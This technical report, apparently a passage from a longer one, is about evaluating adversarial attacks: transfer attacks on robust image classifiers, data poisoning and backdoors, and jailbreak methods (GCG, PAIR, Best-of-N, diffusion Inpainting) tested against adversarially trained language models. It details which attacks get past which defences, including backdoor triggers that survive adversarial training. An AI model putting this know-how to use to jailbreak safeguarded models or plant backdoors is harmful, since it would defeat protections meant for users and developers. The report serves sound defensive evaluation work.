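The two-pixel classifier from the start of the report can serve as a substitute. It computes (2x₁ − x₂ − 40)/10, and the attack on it moves the cat image (100, 150) to (92, 158). Suppose the target computes (2x₁ + x₂ − 330)/10 and also answers "cat" when the score is positive. Its score is 2 on the original image and 1.2 on the transferred one, so the attack fails. An attacker who could see the target's weights would instead darken both pixels to get (92, 142), where the score is −0.4 and the target answers "dog". Training the target on (92, 158) would not help, since it already classifies that image correctly.

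Uesato and colleagues make the same point about defences that clean up the image before classifying it. If an experimenter builds the attack on the network without the cleaning step, the defended version can appear robust merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the undefended network.

The ensemble-trained networks had weaknesses of this kind. With full access to an Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks against itself, an attacker could raise its error rate to 58.3% in only two gradient steps, at a perturbation limit of about 16/255. Ensemble-trained networks had about the same error rates under such attacks.

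A 90% success rate on these networks is still evidence that an attack can overcome training on older transferred images, but it is little evidence that the attack would work on a network trained with PGD, because PGD training uses the worst changes that an attacker with full access could find.

### Current black-box attacks on robust networks

*RobustBlack* first tested attacks on two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained in 2020. A second experiment used nine defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench, including Swin-L, a large transformer with 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. The tests used 5,000 images, and every attack was untargeted, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. All the substitute models were ordinary networks.

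The table gives success rates for some of the attacks. AutoAttack has full access and is there for comparison.

| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Substitute | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
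| Square | Queries | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| Admix | Substitute | 77.90% | 2.68% | 0.87% |
| MI-FGSM | Substitute | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| AutoAttack | Full access | – | 43.84% | 25.98% |

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, every black-box attack except Square succeeded on less than 5% of images. Square ranked fourth against the ordinary network and first by a wide margin against both defended ones. It doesn't rely on a substitute model, so it is no less effective when the target's weaknesses differ from those of ordinary networks.

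More computation barely helped. With four times the budget, TREMBA succeeded on 5.24% of images against the defended ResNet-50, and BASES stayed below 3%. A larger perturbation limit helped more, but the defended model remained much harder to attack. At 16/255, the usual limit in papers on transfer attacks, BASES succeeded on 99.6% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 14% against the defended one. By comparison, the 2022 attack with four substitute models had succeeded on about 90% of images against the ensemble-trained networks.

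The transfer attacks also ranked differently on the two networks at 16/255. TI-FGSM was eighth of nine on the ordinary network, at 83.5% compared with 99.7% for LGV. On the defended ResNet-50 it came first, at 18.0% compared with 15.5%.

Adversarial training stopped most of the black-box attacks at the tight limit. But AutoAttack's result of 43.84% proves that adversarial examples existed for many more images than those attacks broke.

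One defence, which blends a robust network with an ordinary one, ranks second against AutoAttack on RobustBench but did worse than that rank would suggest. MI-FGSM fooled it on 2.03% of images, compared with 1.68% for the much older ResNet-50. The attacks were made using ordinary substitute models, which may resemble the ordinary half of the blend.

### The effect of the substitute

The low success rates are also partly due to the choice of substitute. When *RobustBlack* gave the attacker robust substitutes, the success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES and from 0.53% to 8.16% for GHOST, which randomly varies a single substitute. The effect reversed against the ordinary ResNet-50, where BASES fell from 81.08% to 17.94%.

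In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this on many more targets. They took 71 defended CIFAR-10 networks and 21 defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They set aside three per dataset as substitutes and dropped those that did not run with every attack, which left 66 CIFAR-10 targets and 17 ImageNet targets. They ran nine attacks at the usual RobustBench limits. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the average error rate on CIFAR-10. The defended substitute is the network of medium robustness.

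| Attack | Ordinary substitute, ordinary targets | Ordinary substitute, defended targets | Defended substitute, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 92.5 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 90.6 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| Admix | 90.3 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| PGN | 89.4 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| OPS | 81.6 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| VNI-FGSM | 79.6 | 3.4 | 17.2 |

LGV does best against ordinary targets, OPS against defended targets when the substitute is ordinary, and VNI-FGSM when both are defended. Using a defended substitute raises the best result on defended targets from 4.6 points to 17.2, and on ImageNet from 3.7 points to 8.1. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which used only undefended substitutes, greatly underestimated transfer attacks on defended models.

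The substitute did not have to be especially robust. Across ten defended networks, chosen to range from the least robust to the most, a network's accuracy under AutoAttack had no consistent relation to how well attacks built on it transferred.

LGV gains little from a defended substitute because its retraining step destroys the defence. *RobustBlack* ran AutoAttack on LGV's retrained versions of a robust network and measured 0% accuracy, compared with an average of 51.54% for the versions that GHOST produced. A tester who reports using a "robust substitute" should therefore check that it is still robust after the attack has modified it.

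Results on ordinary targets conflict. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models for *Defense That Attacks* and found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better than attacks built on standard ones. In the two studies above, which used a perturbation limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, robust substitutes did worse against ordinary targets. The limit may explain much of the disagreement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a limit of 16/255, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks on 6.2% of images on average, while PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary networks on 78.5%.

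Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that changes as large as 16/255 can damage the image's content, so that many networks misclassify it even if they share no weakness. They recommend 4/255 instead and count only images that every network in the comparison classified correctly before the attack.

Input diversity, a standard ingredient of transfer attacks, can help with one substitute model and hurt with another. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks with and without it. It raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary substitute, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust one. They tentatively suggest that random resizing averages out noise in the gradient but also distorts its direction, and that a robust network has little noise to remove. The effect was close to zero on CIFAR-100, so it does not hold in general.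 Still, a comparison that gives every attack a robust substitute and leaves input diversity at its default setting may put some attacks at a disadvantage.

### More varied targets

Most of these studies assume that the substitute and the target were trained on the same dataset. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, dropped that assumption, arguing that researchers usually test adversarial training on a narrow and uniform set of models. For each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they trained networks on images from two search engines, with three network designs, four class balances and ten training methods, or 240 combinations per task. They then ran 13 attacks, six of which were simple image edits such as blurring.

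To measure the benefit of a defence, they compared each attack's success rate before and after:

mitigation = (success before − success after) / success before

Mitigation was negative in 20.53% of the assessments, meaning that the defended network did worse than the ordinary one. Of these failures, 72.53% involved attacks in the weakest of five bands, with success rates of at most 20%. If an attack's success rate rises from 2% on the ordinary network to 3% on the defended one, the mitigation is −50%, although the attack succeeds on only one more image in a hundred.

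Three of the nine defences trained on noise or simple image edits instead of attacks that raise the loss, and these three account for 38% of the failures. The other six mixed in only 20% altered images, which is milder than the training Mądry and colleagues used. The study is therefore weak evidence against strong adversarial training, but it is good evidence that mismatches in data source, design and class balance matter. Pairs that differed in all three made up about a quarter of the combinations and 28.7% of the failures, while pairs that matched in all three made up about 4% of the combinations and 1.6% of the failures.

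TI-FGSM did best in Marchiori and colleagues' tests, and Square did poorly. They built Square's images on a substitute model and transferred them to the target, whereas *RobustBlack* let Square query the target, so the attack's name alone is not enough to compare the two results.

### Reporting the three groups of targets separately

A paper on a black-box attack should give separate results for undefended networks, older defended networks such as the three from 2017, and current robust networks. Each group tests something different about the attack, and an average over them mostly reflects the group where success rates vary most. In the CIFAR-10 results with an ordinary substitute, weighting ordinary and defended targets equally would put LGV first, with 47.8 points to 43.1 for OPS, and hide that OPS did better on the defended targets.

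One attack's lead over another on undefended models can also nearly disappear on adversarially trained ones. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues at a limit of 4/255, OPS had an average transfer rate of 14.3% between ordinary networks, compared with 2.8% for PGD. Between adversarially trained networks, the rates were 5.9% for OPS and 5.8% for PGD.

Results for robust targets should also be reported with the target's clean accuracy. Wang, Ge and colleagues use a success rate that includes errors the target makes without an attack. On their adversarially trained target, the ten-step attack without momentum scores 39.7% and GRA, a newer transfer attack, scores 49.7%. On an ordinary Swin transformer, the same attacks score 15.7% and 70.9%. Most of the 39.7% probably consists of images that the defended network would have misclassified anyway. Without the clean error rate, a reader could instead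 conclude that the ten-step attack works better on the defended network than on the ordinary one.

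## Testing attacks on training data

The attacks described so far alter the images that a trained model classifies. An attacker can instead alter the images that a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. In a test of data poisoning, the attacker first alters a training set and releases it, a victim then trains a network on it with adversarial training, and the experimenter measures the damage that remains.

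The attacker cannot change the data after releasing them, so the victim can choose how to train in response. A poisoning test tends to overstate the attack's strength, because the experimenter may miss the victim's best way of training. Tests on a finished model tend to err in the other direction, by overstating the model's robustness.

### Three goals and their scores

Poisoning attacks differ in what they try to achieve, and each goal needs its own score:

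- Some attacks try to lower general accuracy. The score is the trained network's accuracy on unaltered test images, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.
- Others try to cause chosen errors, such as making the network mislabel one particular photograph. The score is the share of trials in which that happens.
- A backdoor attack adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images, so that the network later gives the attacker's label to any image with the trigger. The score is the success rate on images with the trigger, reported together with clean accuracy, which should stay high.

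An attack's success at one goal is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried three kinds of noise as backdoor triggers, each with one fixed pattern per class. Noise that raises the loss worked more than 75% of the time when added to only 20% of the training images. Random noise and noise that lowers the loss had to be added to at least 80% of the images to work about as well, even though noise that lowers the loss is the best of the three at reducing general accuracy.

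### Noise that stops ordinary training

Huang and colleagues wanted to let people post photographs that companies could not use for training. In this case the "attacker" is the owner of the photographs and the "victim" is the company. Adversarial training has a min-max objective, and their method replaces the inner maximum with a minimum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

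The inner step looks for noise δ that makes each image as easy as possible for the current network, and the outer step trains the network on the noisy images. For CIFAR-10, the procedure trains a network for ten steps, then updates the noise on every image with 20 steps of PGD that lower the loss instead of raising it. It repeats this until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

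For example, the two-pixel classifier from the start of the report has a loss of 0.31 on the cat image (100, 150). Moving each pixel eight levels in the direction that lowers the loss gives (108, 142), with a score of 3.4 and a loss of 0.03. In ordinary training, this new image would change the weights only about an eighth as much as the original, so the network would learn little from it.

With a noise limit of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified 19.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.8% after training on clean data. Using one noise pattern per class lowered accuracy to 16.4%. The noise also worked on other network designs.

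Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the low loss, which leaves the network nothing to learn. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) supports a different explanation, that the network learns the noise instead of the picture. The noise from such attacks is linearly separable, meaning a very simple rule can identify an image's class from the noise alone. Artificial noise with this property also ruined training, although nobody had optimised it against a network.

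The right comparison for a partly altered dataset is a network trained only on its clean part. Without this comparison, the effect can seem to disappear when some of the data are clean. With noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%, but training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.3%, so the altered images had added only 2.6 points.

Adversarial training countered the noise much more effectively, reaching about 85% accuracy on the fully altered dataset. Tripling the noise limit to 24/255 while keeping the training limit at 8/255 lowered accuracy only to 79%.

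### Why adversarial training recovers the accuracy

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove why this happens. Suppose the attacker moves an image x to x′, a distance of at most ε. Then x also lies within ε of x′. A victim who trains on x′ against all changes up to ε is guarding against the worst image in a region that contains the original. The loss on the original can't exceed the worst loss in that region. Averaged over all images, this gives

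ordinary loss on the original data ≤ adversarial loss on the altered data

A victim who gets the right-hand side low has also made the left-hand side low, without ever seeing the originals.

In the two-pixel example, if a training attack can change each pixel by up to 8, it moves (108, 142) back to (100, 150) and restores the loss of 0.31. With a limit of 4, it reaches only (104, 146), where the loss is 0.11, so some of the noise's effect remains.

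Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a noise limit and a training limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Toward a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Toward the correct class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
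| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, toward the correct class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| L2C, an earlier attack that trains a noise generator | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |

With adversarial training, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 points from the 85.18% that the same method reached on clean training data. Adding random noise of the same size barely helped, so the victim needs to search for the worst-case change.

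The second row seems to conflict with a finding by Huang and colleagues that noise raising the loss on each image separately did not stop a network from learning. The results probably differ because Tao and colleagues moved all images of a class toward the same wrong class, which ties the noise to the label and gives the network a shortcut.

A training limit below the noise limit can be enough to make an attack fail. With noise of up to 0.5 in the L2 norm, the best training limits were between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that poisons are fragile at training limits smaller than their noise limits. The theorem gives a training limit that guarantees the bound, but an attack may fail at a much smaller one.

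Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on clean data, here by 9.4 points. An experimenter ranking attacks should not count this drop as damage, since it occurs regardless of the attack. The drop does matter to someone protecting photographs, because a company that has to train this way ends up with a worse model. It can be severe on ImageNet, where *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports 76.13% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 47.91% for an adversarially trained one.

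### Attacks built to survive adversarial training

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, observed that Huang's noise lowers the ordinary training loss but not the adversarial one. They therefore put the victim's training attack η inside the objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over δ of max over η of L(θ, x + δ + η, y) ]

Here δ stays within the noise limit, and η stays within the training limit that the attacker expects. The noise now has to keep the loss low even after the victim has made the image harder to classify.

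This can work only if the limit on the noise δ is larger than the limit on η. If η may be as large as δ, the victim's attack can set η = −δ and restore the original image. The worst loss is then at least the loss on the original, whatever noise the attacker picks.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The noise limit is 8/255 throughout. TAP and NTGA are two other attacks on general accuracy. Fu and colleagues prepared the noise in the last column for a training limit of 4/255.

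| Training limit | Clean data | Huang's noise | TAP | NTGA | Fu's robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 48.16% |

Under ordinary training, Huang's noise is the strongest of the four and Fu's is the weakest. At training limits of 2/255 and above, Fu's is by far the strongest. TAP fails almost completely at a training limit of only 1/255, one eighth of its own noise limit.

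How well Fu's noise works depends on the victim's image processing and network as well as the limits. Victims usually crop and flip images at random during training, so Fu and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random crops and flips, as Athalye and colleagues had done against randomised defences. At a training limit of 2/255, the resulting noise reduced accuracy to 30.69%, while noise made without this averaging failed, leaving accuracy at 91.76%. At 4/255, the noise reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.79% to 40.65%, but a DenseNet-121's only from 83.27% to 81.48%.

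Comparing training on all the images with training on only the clean ones shows how much a network still learns from the altered ones. With 80% of the images altered and a training limit of 2/255, training on all the images gave 82.98% accuracy, slightly below the 83.37% from the clean 20% alone, so the altered images were useless. At a limit of 4/255, training on all the images gave 88.09%, compared with 79.41% from the clean ones alone, so the altered images were useful again.

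Each of these training limits is at most half the noise limit, which favours the attacker. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, set both limits to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 13.31 points, about seven times the drop from existing methods and as much as the victim would lose by discarding 83% of the training data. The same drop would reduce the 85.18% accuracy that Tao and colleagues measured on clean data to about 72%.

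The attack entangles the features of different classes, making them harder for the network to separate. Wen and colleagues compute the noise using an adversarially trained reference network. One version pushes each image's internal features away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls them toward the centre of another class.

This result is compatible with the theorem. The victim trains against every image within eight levels of the altered one, and some of these images are 16 levels from the original. If the noise makes these images hard enough to classify, the victim cannot reach a low adversarial loss, and the bound then guarantees very little.

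Wen's attack faced a much harder test than Fu's, so its 13-point drop is not directly comparable with Fu's 41-point drop at a training limit of 4/255. A victim who suspects noise of 8/255 can also train at 8/255, so any result at a lower training limit should be accompanied by one at a training limit equal to the noise limit.

Measuring only clean accuracy can also miss some of the damage. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) targets the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide. The victim model had more than 90% accuracy under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but less than 1% on test images, so checking robustness only on the training data would not have revealed the problem.

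### Chosen errors

An attack that targets a single image needs to alter only a small part of the training set. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents such attacks, designed for use against adversarial training. They changed a small fraction of the training images imperceptibly, left the labels correct, and could control the network's prediction on a chosen image. The theorem of Tao and colleagues does not rule this out, because it bounds the average loss, which one wrong prediction hardly changes.

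Adversarial training still gives some protection, though *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) describes it as partial and as lowering accuracy. The paper proposes a version better suited to poisoning. In each round, a simulated attacker poisons part of the training data to make the network misclassify certain target images, and the network then learns to classify both the poisoned images and the targets correctly. This version gave stronger protection and lowered accuracy less. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore the easier test for an attack on chosen images.

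Tests of attacks on training data need a particularly careful experimental set-up. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that results depend heavily on the set-up, both for attacks that cause chosen errors and for those that plant backdoors, and that methods with the same goal had not been tested under the same conditions.

### Backdoors

Whether adversarial training removes a backdoor depends largely on whether the trigger is among the changes the victim trains against. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the trigger worked every time after ordinary training, even when the attacker had altered only 5% of the training set. After PGD adversarial training, it worked at most 5% of the time at every share tested. The network's loss under attack on its own training data rose from 0.09 with clean data to 0.41 at the largest share,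 which could warn the victim.

A bright patch in the corner changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so training within that limit never removes it. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of adversarial training and found that protection depends on the threat model used in training. Training on spatial adversarial examples, which shift or rotate the image, gave notable protection against patch triggers. Combining different kinds of adversarial training gave satisfactory protection across different backdoors.

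Tao and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that adversarial training can even make a backdoor stronger. A plausible reason is that the training attack spoils many faint but useful patterns in the image and leaves the patch intact, so the network relies more on the patch.

A small trigger can also survive adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. On three CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not lower the backdoor's success rate. Good accuracy under PGD is therefore no evidence that a network is free of backdoors, so experimenters have to separately measure the success rate on images with the trigger.

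### When a simpler defence is the harder test

Compressing the training images is an alternative to adversarial training that takes less computation. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, compressed the altered images and then trained on them in the ordinary way. Averaged over 12 attacks on general accuracy, this restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73%, slightly better than adversarial training. It also worked better against noise under norms that the victim had not expected. An attack tested only against adversarial training may therefore fail against a victim who saves the images as low-quality JPEGs.

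*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that earlier backdoor attacks with invisible triggers fail after image compression. Its own attack is designed to account for compression and works much better after recompression, though how well depends on the compression strength.

Adding clean data is simpler still. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 75.6% to 84.2% accuracy against three attacks when 5% of the images were clean, and 87.6% to 91.2% when 20% were. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) disputes the common belief that 20% clean data cancels such attacks, and presents one designed to keep working on a partly altered dataset. As with Huang's noise, though, much of the accuracy after training on a mixed dataset may come from the clean images alone.

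Benchmarks increasingly test several defences side by side. Qin et al. (2024), in *APBench*, tested nine attacks on general accuracy against eight defences and four common ways of varying the training images, and judged existing attacks glaringly inadequate for protecting privacy. Another *SoK*, a 2025 benchmark unrelated to the survey cited earlier, covers more than 32 poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It tests both attackers who alter data and attackers who alter the model updates they send in, which most studies had treated separately. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified criteria for unlearnable examples. Tests may also need to cover victims who start from a network trained on other data. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists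 a paper from this year on how vulnerable unlearnable examples are to such pretraining.

Adversarial training is a fair test of an attack when the changes it trains against include the attacker's. In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, the choice of changes decided the result. Each training image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and either part was enough to tell the class. Ordinary networks used only the digit, and when Tao and colleagues randomised the digits, a VGG-16 scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training in which every pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, scored 51.6%. When the training attack could instead change the digit completely but not the photograph, the score rose to 91.2%.

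## Testing attacks on language models

The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers also test jailbreaks on adversarially trained models, but they cannot reuse the fixed rules of an image test.

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the attacker can only swap one token for another. Gradients suggest which swaps might help, and the attack then has to try them. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) counts 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request for GCG, a gradient-based attack, at its default settings. AutoAttack needed at most a few thousand passes per image.

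Text attacks have no perturbation limit, since a chatbot's user can type almost anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolbox for testing attacks on language models, notes that these models lack a natural counterpart to the norm limits that make image attacks comparable. Experimenters can instead cap the attacker's queries, time or computation.

Scoring an attack on a language model also requires deciding whether the reply is harmful, whereas a program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong. Usually a second language model, the judge, scores each reply, and the experimenter counts scores above a threshold as successful attacks.

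### How the reference models are made

Adversarial training needs an attack in its inner loop, and the methods for language models differ mainly in what that attack changes.

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, introduced a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). During training, an attack optimises prompts against the model, and the model learns to refuse them. R2D2 is the closest text counterpart to PGD training on images, but it requires repeated, slow searches through tokens.

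Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids that search. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. Embeddings can change by any amount, so gradient steps work on them much as they do on pixels. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, report that attacking the embeddings takes orders of magnitude less computation than attacking the text. In one version of the method, the inner loop looks for

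max over δ of [ log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ]

where x is the embedded request and δ is the change. Suppose the model gives a short harmful reply a probability of 1% and a refusal 90%. The expression is then log 0.01 − log 0.9, or about −4.5. If a change δ brings both probabilities to 30%, it rises to 0. Training adjusts the weights to push it back down, while a second loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful.

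The altered embeddings generally match no real words, so no user could type them. Training on them still protected models against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a simplified model, a bound on the error under text attacks shrinks as the embedding changes used in training get larger.

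Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in a model's intermediate layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) finds these perturbations with PGD under an L2 limit. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings.

Circuit breakers are often listed with adversarially trained models, but *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents them as an alternative to adversarial training. The method changes the internal representations that produce harmful output, so that the reply breaks down when the model starts to write something harmful. Unlike adversarial training, it does not search for the worst input. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) argues that the method's claimed robustness to embedding attacks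 may be overestimated. Beating circuit breakers therefore does not show that an attack can beat adversarial training.

### Five attacks on the same models

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several defences on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, two open models from 2024 that are much smaller than today's leading ones. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench, and five attacks:

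- GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request over 20 rounds, using the target's replies as feedback.
- Best-of-N (BoN) tries 1,000 randomly garbled copies of the request.
- Direct sends the unaltered request 1,000 times and samples a new reply each time.
- Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap anywhere in a text and so can write prompts that fit a given reply.

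An attack broke a request if any of its attempts got a reply that the StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of requests that each attack broke, and the last column gives the percentage that at least one of the five attacks broke.

| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
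| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion-only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no added defence | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

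BoN and Inpainting succeed about equally often on the undefended Llama model. After CAT, BoN succeeds on none of the requests, while Inpainting still succeeds on 88. Someone who tested the CAT model with only the other four attacks would have found no success rate above 13% and might have called the model robust. By contrast, the strong gradient attacks on the network from Mądry and colleagues left it with similar accuracies.

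PAIR had only 20 rounds, while BoN, Direct and Inpainting each had about 1,000, so PAIR's low success rates may partly reflect fewer attempts. Comparisons among the other three are fairer. With 100 requests, a success rate of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too small to explain a gap of 88 points.

The scoring rule matters more. *All you need to break LLMs* (2026) also ran Inpainting on a LAT version of Llama 3 8B, with a threshold of 0.8 and 512 attempts, and found a success rate less than a quarter of the 94% that Hu and colleagues measured. Inpainting still beat GCG and BoN in that test, so the weakness appears to be real, but its size is uncertain. False alarms from the judge may account for part of the 94%. The number of attempts alone can't explain such false alarms, because BoN and Direct had about as many attempts under the same judge and scored 0% and 1%.

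A model that refused every request would resist all five attacks and be useless. Hu and colleagues therefore also measured what the defences cost, in percent:

| Model and defence | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 66.0 | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 |
| CAT | 46.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| LAT | 44.4 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2 | 63.6 | 81.5 | 53.3 |
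| MixAT | 45.6 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 |
| Diffusion-only | 53.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no added defence | 74.8 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| CAT | 54.4 | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 |
| MixAT | 38.8 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 |

XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that only look harmful. The other three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT all lowered the XSTest score by about 20 points or more, while the other scores fell much less. Circuit breakers seem to avoid this drop, but their training data included XSTest.

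### Model-specific and data-specific weaknesses

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of prompt. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model and rarely works on others. They put GCG and BoN in this group. A data-specific prompt is natural text of the kind that harmful replies tend to follow. Because language models learn from much the same text, such a prompt tends to work on many of them. The team made attacks on Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models, including two defended versions of Llama 3. Inpainting prompts transferred far better than those from GCG or BoN.

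Adversarial training can make a model robust to prompts similar to those it was trained on but leave it vulnerable to wordings unlike any of them. Hu and colleagues cite models that refuse a request but comply once someone rephrases or translates it.

The paper's own defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), is meant to cover more wordings. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, a diffusion language model generates 1,000 prompts, and the 16 that work best go into the training set. CAT then attacks the embeddings of those prompts. "Diffusion-only" in the tables is the same method without the embedding attack.

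Comparing the variants gives the best evidence for the distinction. On Llama 3, CAT alone cut BoN's success rate to 0% but left Inpainting's at 88%. Diffusion-only training left BoN at 88% and Inpainting at 23%. DAT, which combines the two, brought both down. The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment, the 16 best prompts per behaviour left Inpainting with a 22% success rate, one good prompt left 54%, and the 16 worst left 61%.

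A theorem in the paper links the defence's success to the quality of the generated prompts:

| R_true − R_generated | ≤ 2Mε

R_true is the average worst-case loss over natural prompts for harmful replies, and R_generated is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest possible loss, and ε here measures how much the two prompt distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true distribution of natural prompts is unknown.

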